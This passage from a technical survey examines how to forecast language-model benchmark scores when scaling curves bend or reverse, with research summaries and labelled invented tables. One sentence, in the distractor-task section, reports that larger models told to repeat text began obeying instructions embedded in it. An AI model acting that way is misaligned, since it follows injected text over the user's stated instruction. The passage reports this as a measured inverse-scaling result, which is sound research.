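This would be an advantage over fitting one family alone. Family B's own errors only rise, and extending that trend by 0.10 for each factor of ten would give an error of 0.80 at 10^24. The pooled hump gives 0.40, because family A already has results at that level of capability. But this works only if the reversal depends on the shared capability and not on something particular to each family. The pooling methods in this section that fit an explicit curve all use links that cannot turn, so we have no test here of whether this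 works on real models.

### A U made from two families

Mixing families can also create a bend that none of them has. Ruan and colleagues' published table includes scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The next table lists eight of their models in order of compute, four from the Pythia family and four from Alibaba's Qwen1.5. HellaSwag tests common sense, and MMLU tests knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

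| Model | Compute (10^21 operations) | TruthfulQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.13 | 48 | 27 | 25 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.74 | 41 | 41 | 26 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.0 | 36 | 61 | 27 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 38 | 49 | 39 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.6 | 33 | 70 | 26 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 57.6 | 47 | 72 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 51 | 79 | 62 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 60 | 86 | 77 |

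Plotted together, the TruthfulQA scores form a U with its lowest point at about 2 × 10^22 operations, but the Pythia scores only fall and the Qwen1.5 scores only rise. The pooled curve can't show whether both families follow a U, with Pythia on the left side and Qwen1.5 on the right, or respond to scale differently because of how their developers trained them.

If the models are lined up by capability, the answer still depends on which capability is used. Pythia 12B and Qwen1.5 4B have nearly the same HellaSwag score, but their TruthfulQA scores differ by 14 points. All the Pythia models score close to chance on MMLU, so their MMLU scores barely change as their TruthfulQA scores fall.

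Using several capability scores helps with this. If accuracy on the target falls with one score and rises with another, z can decrease with compute in one family and increase in another, and the S-curve can then represent both. Setting the weights from three models (the smallest and largest Pythia and the largest Falcon) gives this rough formula, with all scores as fractions:

TruthfulQA = 0.46 − 0.34 × HellaSwag + 0.42 × MMLU

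For the four Falcon models, from smallest to largest, the formula gives 35, 31, 41 and 45 per cent, and the measured scores are 36, 34, 42 and 45. It reproduces the dip at the second model because HellaSwag improves first and MMLU hardly changes until the third model. However, the formula is 11 points too low for the largest Qwen1.5 model and 8 points too high for the smallest, so the two benchmark scores do not capture every difference between the families. The measured Falcon dip is less than two points and could be noise.

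A weighted sum of measured scores can therefore turn within a family if the capabilities improve at different stages, even though the link itself cannot turn. But along the straight lines in step 3, every capability improves at a constant rate with log compute, so the turn disappears when a forecaster uses those lines to extrapolate to a larger model.

### Forecasting a family from one model

Ruan and colleagues' straight lines need at least two models from a family, and more to be reliable. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this to one by giving all families the same slopes. In their formula, the skill k of a model in family i is

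θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 (log N)(log D)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only α_ik, the family's efficiency at that skill, differs between families. The formula then converts a weighted sum of the skills into a benchmark score, using a curve that starts at the score expected from random guessing and only rises. In one version, the curve is a small neural network with no negative weights, which keeps it from falling.

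With three skills, a new family adds three unknown constants, and one model's scores on 12 benchmarks are enough to estimate them. Maia Polo and colleagues collected results for 30 families and tested the method on some of them, one at a time. For each, they hid every model except the smallest and predicted the rest. Their errors were often lower than those of formulas based on compute alone. They also forecast how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 would write code without using any of its benchmark results. That test is closer to what a forecaster needs than Ruan and colleagues' main tests.

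The product term allows some reversals even though the link doesn't. With D fixed, the slope in log N is β_k1 + β_k3 log D, so a skill can fall with size in a family trained on little data and rise in one trained on a lot. Pythia used 0.3 trillion tokens and the Qwen1.5 models between 2.4 and 4 trillion, so the formula could in principle represent their opposite trends on TruthfulQA. If data grow in proportion to size, the skill is a quadratic in log N and can have one turning point. Maia Polo and colleagues added the term because the benefit of size may depend on the amount of data, but they don't report testing it on tasks that reverse.

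When families share slopes, a family's one measured model can move the whole curve up or down but cannot change its shape. If a new family's performance will decline for reasons specific to that family, the forecast will still follow the other families' trend. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that the learned link may extrapolate badly to models very different from those in the fit.

### Training on the test task

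Some differences between families have little to do with general efficiency. Developers increasingly train on material that resembles benchmark tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". The term does not imply that a model has seen the test questions themselves.

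Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point.

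Two further experiments support their explanation. Giving only the older models extra task training produced gaps of 9 and 22 points over the originals, similar to the gaps between new and old models. They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and a science test called ARC. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, newer models had almost no advantage. When the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

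The newer models' 19-point advantage can easily create a false break in a pooled curve. The newer models in the comparison all used at least 7 × 10^21 operations, while the older ones started at about 10^20. The pooled curve therefore appears to steepen where the newer models begin, even if scale has the same effect in every family.

Task training also moves real breaks. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. After training on 64,000 task examples, the rise began at 5.6 × 10^20, less than a twentieth of the compute. Two families with different amounts of task examples in their training data could have breaks that far apart, and pooling them by compute would blur both breaks into one gradual bend.

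Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task training before comparing them. Before this training, Pythia had looked no better than guessing and Qwen1.5 had looked clearly superior, but afterward Pythia, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 followed very similar curves. For a task whose scaling trend reverses, the training may change the curve being studied, since it might remove the mistake that made a large model do worse. The forecast would then apply only to models with that training.

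### Do the scores measure capabilities?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions whether scores from principal component analysis have construct validity, that is, whether they measure the capabilities they are supposed to measure. Kearns argues that model size affects benchmark results so strongly that the main component is largely a stand-in for size. Principal component analysis also makes no allowance for measurement error, so mislabelled answers and other quirks of the chosen benchmarks affect the scores.

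Kearns proposes a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence benchmark results, with a separate error term for each benchmark. The model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did. However, Ruan and colleagues' scores predicted performance on the emergent tasks much better than parameter count did, so the scores must reflect more than size.

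The criticism matters for curves that bend because pooling is useful only if the horizontal axis carries information beyond compute or parameter count. If a capability score mostly tracks size, families whose curves bend at different sizes will not line up when plotted against that score.

### The best models at each level of compute

Instead of modelling a typical family, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate what the best models achieve with a given amount of compute. They used about 5,000 models with published results and tested another 2,400 themselves. Most of these are versions of a smaller number of base models that other developers have trained further. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of accuracy:

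q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log C)))

The slope b cannot be negative. The fitting method penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2 per cent of models end up above the curve. The method doesn't fit the maximum score because a single odd result could determine it. For example, one model with a billion parameters scored 83 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36 per cent.

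To test whether the curves stay valid over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This is a wide margin, since it allows anything from none to 4 per cent of new models to exceed the curve. The average error in this share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The checks covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show whether the curves can forecast larger models.

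On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics benchmark, newer models kept scoring above the curve. In a separate fit to size and release date, the 98th-percentile score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. If a pooled dataset contains mostly small models from early years and large ones from later years, much of that progress will look like an effect of scale.

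These curves are of little use for finding reversals, because neither the S-curve nor the more flexible formula that Zhang and colleagues also tried can fall as compute increases. A high percentile can also keep rising when many models decline, as long as a few at each level of compute do not. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute quite often scored lower than ones with less, whereas the upper limit for further-trained models rose much more consistently. But comparisons between base models from different families don't show that any one family's curve has a turning point.

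They also ran their own principal component analysis. Three components explained about 95 per cent of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. This weakens the case for extrapolating the second and third capability scores, which the pooled S-curve would need in order to distinguish families that respond differently to scale.

### A network trained on real training runs

The methods above pool models using a formula chosen in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead describes NeuNeu, a neural network that learned from published training runs how accuracy tends to develop. It was trained only on real curves, whereas NSL-PFN was trained on synthetic ones. The curves came from 144 models, one for each combination of six sizes (90 million to 1 billion parameters) and 24 datasets. Each model was evaluated on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves.

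The network takes as input a model's accuracy on a task during the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 words of ordinary text. It then predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that maps average loss to accuracy.

The two methods had different information. The S-curve was given the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would not know, but none of the new model's accuracy results. Most of NeuNeu's advantage came from the new model's early accuracy results. A version of the network that used only these, without the text probabilities, achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement.

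NeuNeu also worked on some models from families it hadn't trained on, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its error rose less on unfamiliar families than the errors of the S-curve and a one-break BNSL, which were each about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. When the researchers withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from training, NeuNeu's error on those tasks was slightly lower than when it trained on all 66.

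The network has no built-in formula, so it can predict a decline or a reversal if it has learned to recognize the early signs. The researchers cite inverse scaling as one reason to abandon fixed formulas, but they do not report a separate error for tasks on which accuracy declines. The overall average error could be low even if forecasts were poor on a few tasks. For example, if the error were 8 points on 6 tasks and 1.4 on the other 60, the mean would still be 2.0.

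To forecast across model sizes instead of along a training run, such a network would need training data from many families, each with enough sizes to show a turning point. NeuNeu's training data include only six sizes.

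## Predicting a bend from the parts of a score

A forecaster can get more information by pooling, which gives more models to fit, or by splitting each model's score into parts and forecasting the parts separately. An average can turn because its parts move in different directions, even if no part turns.

Suppose a test has two equally large groups of questions. With each tenfold increase in model size, accuracy on the first group falls by 8 percentage points, while accuracy on the second rises by 2 points, then 4, 8 and 16. The average changes by −3, −2, 0 and +4 points. Someone with three models would see only the first two changes. The doubling gains in the second group would suggest that the average will soon start rising, though someone looking only at the average could easily predict a further decline.

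The sum of two power laws has a similar structure, but fitting it means inferring both terms from their total. Measuring the parts separately avoids that problem, but it helps with forecasting only if the part that will cause the bend is already changing in small models.

### A distractor task learned first

Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with U-shaped scaling contains two tasks, the true one and an easier distractor. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can do the true task, so accuracy recovers. In Negation QA, for example, a question might ask what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The distractor task is to answer as if the "not" were missing.

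Performance can also improve first and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this on a task that tells models to repeat text and ignore any instructions inside it. Loss improved up to about 10^21 operations as models learned to repeat the text, then got worse as larger models began to follow the embedded instructions.

Wei and colleagues called their explanation speculative and did not test it directly. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, measured the two parts for negated questions. In their model, accuracy on a two-option negated question is

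accuracy = q s + (1 − q)(1 − s)

Here q is accuracy on the same questions without the negation, and s is the probability that the model takes the negation into account. The model answers correctly if it takes the negation into account and would get the ordinary question right, or if it ignores the negation and would get the ordinary question wrong.

In this invented example, q rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, and the odds s/(1 − s) triple.

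| Parameters | q | s | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 55% | 2% | 45% |
| 10 billion | 65% | 6% | 37% |
| 100 billion | 75% | 16% | 33% |
| 1 trillion | 85% | 36% | 40% |
| 10 trillion | 95% | 62% | 61% |

Extrapolating q and s separately would predict the recovery, even though the accuracies of the first three models look like a decline that is levelling off. If both parts keep improving and q is above one half, accuracy must be rising by the time s reaches one half, because its slope is (2q − 1)s′ − (1 − 2s)q′, where s′ and q′ are the slopes of s and q.

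The weak point is s, which is small when the forecaster needs to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues measured it by asking models to tell negated questions from ordinary ones. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this test, so the first three models in the example would score only 51, 53 and 58 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of s is about 3 points, which is larger than s itself in the smallest model. Accuracy at a trillion parameters would be 34 per cent if the odds only doubled after 100 billion parameters, and 45 per cent if they quadrupled.

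The real measurements showed even fewer early signs of the bend. The next table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a series of OpenAI models on 100 questions, alongside the accuracy their formula implies.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Telling negated from ordinary | Negated questions | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% | 14% |
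| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% | 85% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% | 93% |

The formula gives the right shape but misses by as much as 29 points. The first three models could not distinguish negated questions from ordinary ones, so nobody could have extrapolated the recovery from their scores. The last two models are later versions of davinci, so the recovery may not be an effect of size at all. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is meant to explain trends, not to predict scores.

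Their training experiment is better evidence for the explanation. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences, a small share of which contained a negated statement. When that share was 0.01 per cent, larger models did worse on negated statements. At 0.1 per cent, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1 per cent it rose throughout. Training for three passes instead of one turned the decline at 0.01 per cent into a U-shaped curve. With more exposure to negation, performance therefore began to improve at smaller model sizes, as the explanation implies.

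A two-option test can't show whether the distractor task causes the errors, because the only wrong answer is also the distractor's answer. Adding a second wrong option would help. If larger models chose both wrong options more often, and not mainly the distractor's, that would be evidence against the explanation. The explanation would fail if accuracy fell on negated questions but stayed flat on ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues caution that measuring performance on the distractor task alone is an imperfect test, since the two tasks may also share skills.

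McKenzie and colleagues apply the distractor explanation to only some of their tasks. They attribute the drop in performance on others to memorized text overriding the prompt, or to imitation of human mistakes, and say it is harder to predict whether performance on those tasks will recover.

### Using hints to reveal a hidden part

If small models score at chance on the part that matters, making the test easier may reveal differences between them. For example, when Zhang and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, davinci's score at telling negated questions from ordinary ones rose from 51 to 94 per cent, while babbage and curie stayed at chance.

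van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They give models varying amounts of help, for example by showing part of a worked solution or by mixing in a stronger model's predictions. They then fit one S-curve to accuracy as a function of both scale and help, and read off the forecast at zero help. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 on the GSM8K mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 per cent. An S-curve fitted without hints was 13 points too low.

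Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a rise after a flat start. Their fitted curve can't reverse with scale, so they did not test whether hints can predict a turning point. A forecaster could apply the method to s alone, which should only rise, and then put the result into the formula for negated questions. The forecast at zero help will be wrong if the hint also changes the distractor's pull.

### Easy and hard questions

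The distractor explanation requires guessing what the competing tasks are. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, avoid this by sorting questions by difficulty. They studied tasks on which accuracy stays flat over a wide range of compute and then climbs, so the bend they wanted to forecast is a break, not usually a turning point in the average.

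They tested 56 models from many families and scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the model's probability for the correct option divided by its total probability for all the listed options. They measured a question's difficulty by its average score among models with less compute than the level at which accuracy starts to rise sharply.

On six multiple-choice tasks, scores on hard questions fell and then recovered, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on easy questions began their second rise, which was about where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. The pattern did not appear on three tasks where accuracy improves steadily with compute.

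Wu and Lo forecast the climb in four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three equal groups and set the middle one aside.
2. Using only models below the take-off, fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard group's, both as functions of log compute.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models.

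Wu and Lo tested this on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian, holding out models above about 3 × 10^22, 6 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 operations respectively. On MMLU, the method predicted the climb, but an S-curve fitted to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve came fairly close but missed the acceleration. They show these comparisons only as plots, with no error figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

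The forecasts depend on the polynomial degree. For easy questions, degree 7 gave poor forecasts, while degrees 3 and 5 worked, except that degree 3 was too flat for the Persian questions. For hard questions, degree 2 worked but 4 and 6 did not. The number of groups mattered little. Most forecasts kept their shape when Wu and Lo held out more models, but the degree-5 forecast for MMLU failed when they lowered the cutoff to about 2 × 10^22 operations.

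The predicted recovery also comes partly from the choice of polynomial. A degree-2 curve that falls more and more slowly must eventually rise. A polynomial of odd degree that rises at the far left must also rise at the far right. Wu and Lo used only odd degrees for easy questions and only even degrees for hard ones because they had seen both groups improve beyond the take-off. They also located the take-off by eye, using the full curve. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly objects that the method relies on retrospective data, which may limit its use on new tasks. So although Wu and Lo tested the method on held-out models, they had to know where the curve bends to make the forecast.

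Sorting the questions by the models' own scores could also create mirror-image curves. Suppose that small models spread their probability evenly over four options, and that medium-sized models put 0.55 on one option because of an irrelevant cue, such as its position in the list. On questions where the cue favours the correct answer, the score rises from −0.56 to −0.20. On the others, it falls to −0.72. The first group would be classed as easy and the second as hard, even though the scores changed only because of the cue. If larger models stopped using the cue, the curves would converge again.

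In one of Wu and Lo's examples, a question from their easiest group asks roughly how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave the four options average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, in the order listed. To check whether the sorting produced the opposing curves, a researcher could sort the questions using one set of model families and see whether the curves disappear in the scores of another.

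The only data the method needs are each model's probabilities for each question. But a degree-5 polynomial has six constants, so a single family of five models cannot determine it. Wu and Lo had enough points because they pooled families, but pooling can itself create bends.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use a version of difficulty sorting that needs no knowledge of the large model. They have each small model answer every question 100 times and group questions whose success rates change similarly with model size. They then extrapolate the success rate of each suitable group and use these predictions to estimate the full score. For a model with 70 billion parameters, their predictions had an average error of 1.55 per cent across eight benchmarks.

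This is good evidence that splitting a score can improve a forecast, but not that it can predict a reversal. Xu and colleagues extrapolate only the groups whose accuracy rises with model size, using a formula whose predicted accuracy cannot fall as models grow. The groups they discard may contain evidence of a coming decline.

### Successful and failed training runs

A score can also be an average over training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another, with 250 models at each size that differed only in seed. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60.

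As the models got wider, their mean accuracy fell and then rose. But the results often split into two clusters, with some runs mastering the longer sequences and others failing. Among successful runs, meaning those with at least 50 per cent accuracy, the mean kept improving. The U-shaped curve in the overall mean came from the probability of success, which fell and then recovered. Adding layers instead of width did not produce a U-shaped curve.

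If failed runs score zero, the mean is the success rate multiplied by the average score of the successful runs. In an invented example:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Average accuracy when they do | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Mean over all runs | 48% | 27% | 76% |

A study with one run per size would not show any of these rows in full. There is a 34 per cent chance that the small and large models succeed and the medium one fails, which looks like a deep U. In 22 per cent of cases only the large model succeeds, which looks like a sudden breakthrough, and in 14 per cent all three succeed, which looks like steady improvement. Using the same seed for every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

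Zhao and colleagues looked for the same clustering in larger language models. To avoid training from scratch, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained each further with 80 different seeds. A tenth of the training text came from MMLU. The runs with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups, one near zero accuracy, which had not learned the answer format, and one at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all the runs were in the upper group. This shows that clustering can occur on a standard benchmark, but mean accuracy rose with size, so it isn't an example of a U-shaped curve.

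Larger models can vary more between seeds than smaller ones. On a grammar task, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100 per cent and some scored zero. A forecaster who measured seed noise only at the smallest size would have badly underestimated the noise at six layers. Training loss would not have revealed the problem either, since its distribution across seeds in the MMLU experiment was smooth and had a single peak.

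To forecast a turn from success rates, a researcher needs many runs at each size. With 20 runs each, the difference between success rates of 60 and 30 per cent is only about twice its standard error. Zhao and colleagues explained the U only after seeing it. Their explanation leaves open why the probability of success fell as the models got wider, and it would not apply to a task where the runs at each size form a single cluster that moves down and then up. Developers usually release only one model per size, so outsiders can't check which kind of U they are looking at.

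### Probability given to wrong answers

A multiple-choice score combines probabilities that may follow different trends. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the score's calculation step by step for five model families. The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer, divides that answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

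On the science test ARC Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log probability of the correct answer. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. This happens because both scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three, but wrong if it is all on one of them.

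An invented question shows how this can produce a U without the correct answer ever becoming less likely.

| Relative size | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | right |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.030 | wrong |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.060 | wrong |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.070 | right |

Both probabilities rise throughout, but the result changes twice because the wrong option's probability rises faster at first and then slows down. If both were straight lines on logarithmic axes, they could cross only once. Even then, average accuracy could form a U if some questions went from right to wrong at small sizes and others went from wrong to right at larger ones.

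Wu and Lo's results suggest that this happens in real models. When they used the probability of the correct option without dividing by the other options, no group of arithmetic or Persian questions got worse at any scale. The declines they had seen on those two tasks therefore came from wrong options gaining probability faster than the correct one.

Likelihood and accuracy can also trend in opposite directions. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studied how the benefit of retrieval, which gives a model documents to consult, depends on the model's size and training. Larger and more heavily trained models benefited more on all six benchmarks when the benefit was measured by accuracy, but less on five of the six when it was measured by the probability of the correct answer.

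The extra data are easy to collect, because a researcher only has to save the probability of every option on every question. Forecasting with them is harder because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, shifts between wrong answers do not average out over many questions, so a forecaster would need a separate trend for each option on each question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, so it may be possible to fit such trends. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

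They left forecasting to future work, so their study explains why accuracy is hard to predict but does not predict a turn. A direct test would fit each answer option's trend on small models, then use those trends to predict which questions a larger held-out model gets right. If these predictions were no better than ones based on the correct option alone, the wrong options' trends would be too noisy to help with forecasting, even if they cause the reversals.

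## Choosing which models to train

A researcher who trains models to make a forecast must choose their sizes, the number of runs at each size and how much to tune them. The largest models take most of the compute budget. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that if the data grow in proportion to model size, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

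### Spacing and the largest size

If error follows a pure power law, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log errors. The weight on size j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

Here K is the number of sizes, u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms and u* is the logarithm of the size to be forecast. Lourie and colleagues give an example with four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, for which the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A 1 per cent mistake in the largest model's score therefore shifts the forecast by 1 per cent, while the same mistake in the second-smallest model's score has no effect. For a forecast two steps beyond the largest, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3.

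Spreading the sizes over a wider range makes the denominator larger, so mistakes generally do less damage. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested simple rules for choosing runs on 30 sets of published training results, using a fixed power-law formula. It scored forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average of the held-out values. With 2 per cent of the full budget, choosing the cheapest runs in every series gave a median R² of −1.46. Starting with the cheapest and most expensive run in each series, then filling the gap between them, gave −0.005. The wider spread helped a great deal, but at this budget its forecasts were still no better than that average.

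Training models close to the target size helps less consistently. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling curves to the losses of 485 published models, predicting the loss of each family's largest model from those of its smaller ones. Including models closer in size to the target usually improved the forecast, but the effect was not strong or consistent. For GPT-3, OPT and Gopher, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's loss with an error below 10 per cent.

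Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, because that model's loss was unusually high or low. Choshen and colleagues tried to identify such models by leaving out each one in turn and predicting it from the rest. In 58 per cent of cases, dropping the model hardest to predict hurt the forecast more than dropping any other. They consider five models a safe number and leave open how best to space their sizes.

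Even many runs at several sizes may not determine the floor. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because their estimated floors varied widely. The same problem affected a comparison of two transformer designs. In the extrapolated curves, the design that did worse at the tested sizes eventually overtook the other when each was fitted with its own floor, but not when they shared one.

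### Repeated seeds and checkpoints

Choshen and colleagues recommend training more sizes instead of repeating seeds, since each new size helps average out the noise and adds a point to the curve. This works if the formula is right, but if the curve might turn, a high error at one size could come from a bad seed or mark the start of a rise.

Training a larger model, further past the turn, can still take less compute than repeating runs. The earlier curve, y = 0.3 x^(−0.3) + 0.1 x^(0.3), has its lowest error at 6.2 billion parameters. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.7 per cent, so a rise must reach about 11 per cent to exceed two standard errors. The curve has risen that far above its lowest point by 30 billion parameters. With four runs at each size, the rise would be detectable at 19 billion,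 but the eight runs would use about 70 per cent more compute than single runs at 6.2 and 30 billion.

Checkpoints improve the fit with little extra compute, but Choshen and colleagues recommend discarding those from the first 10 billion tokens of training, when the loss is erratic. Discarding them reduced the forecast error from more than 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent for some model families, including OPT and Pythia.

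Lourie and colleagues saved each training run at eight evenly spaced points. To make these checkpoints more like finished models, they trained each one for 25 per cent more steps while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. This extra training cut the squared error of their forecasts by 98 per cent.

A partly trained copy of the target model is more informative than checkpoints of small models for finding a bend in the scaling curve as model size grows, because it shows how a model of the target size compares with smaller ones after the same amount of training. But according to Choshen and colleagues, predicting the final loss may require 30 per cent of the target model's training run, which uses about 30 times as much compute as fully training a model one-tenth the size.

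### Tuning effort and false bends

Lourie and colleagues found that tuning affected their scaling curves more than any other choice. They fitted the curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. Each configuration was a random combination of seven settings, including the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of data processed at each training step).

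With four configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 configurations gave an accurate one. The researchers scored all four fits against the best configurations from their whole search, which included more than 800 configurations at each of the smaller sizes.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random configurations therefore have a 72 per cent chance of all missing this range with the smaller model and a 27 per cent chance with the larger one.

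Uneven tuning could therefore produce a bend that disappears when every model is well tuned. This is an inference from Lourie and colleagues' formulas, not one of their results. They calculate the average gap between the best loss from M random configurations and the best possible loss, ignoring seed noise. If losses near the optimum span a range R, the gap is R/(M + 1) when two settings effectively matter, and 2R/((M + 1)(M + 2)) when only one does. They estimate that the effective number of settings falls to one as models grow.

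Suppose a researcher spends the same amount of compute on each of four model sizes, each twice as large as the last. Each doubling quadruples the compute per run, so the number of configurations the researcher can try falls from 64 at the smallest size to 1 at the largest. Suppose also that R is 0.4, and that two settings matter at the two smaller sizes but only one at the two larger sizes.

| Relative size | Configurations tried | Best possible loss | Average shortfall | Expected measured loss |
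|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.400 | 0.006 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.330 | 0.024 | 1.354 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.270 | 0.027 | 1.297 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.215 | 0.133 | 1.348 |

The best possible loss keeps falling as models get larger, but the measured loss rises at the largest size. Trying four configurations at every size would distort the curve in a different way. The expected losses would be 1.48, 1.41, 1.30 and 1.24, and the large drop between the second and third sizes would falsely look like a break.

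To check whether tuning caused the bend, a researcher can try more configurations at the model sizes around it. If the best losses keep improving and the bend shrinks, tuning caused at least part of it.

### Letting the forecast choose the next run

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automate the choice of runs. Their method, SL², needs a formula, a list of possible runs with their costs, and the large models whose results the researcher wants to forecast. It has five steps:

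1. Carry out the cheapest runs on the list, 2.5 for each constant in the formula.
2. Fit the formula from 64 starting points. Group the solutions that make similar forecasts, and weight each group by how plausible the data make it.
3. For each remaining run, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty of the forecast. A result can do this by narrowing the range of forecasts within a group or by favouring one group over another.
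4. Divide that reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, and carry out the run with the highest score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Li and colleagues tested SL² on recorded results from eight tasks, with 65 formulas in all. The three budgets were 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the cost of all the runs for six tasks, and 20, 35 and 50 per cent for the other two. The table gives R² averaged over the tasks, with scores below −1 counted as −1.

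| How the runs were chosen | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| To reduce forecast uncertainty around the single best fit | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Fitting all the runs gave an average of 0.71, less than SL² achieved with its largest budget. If a formula is only approximately right, many low-compute runs can pull the curve away from the large models' results. Most of the improvement came from choosing runs for their effect on the forecast, since the simpler method that also does this scored almost as well. Considering several rival fits added little on average.

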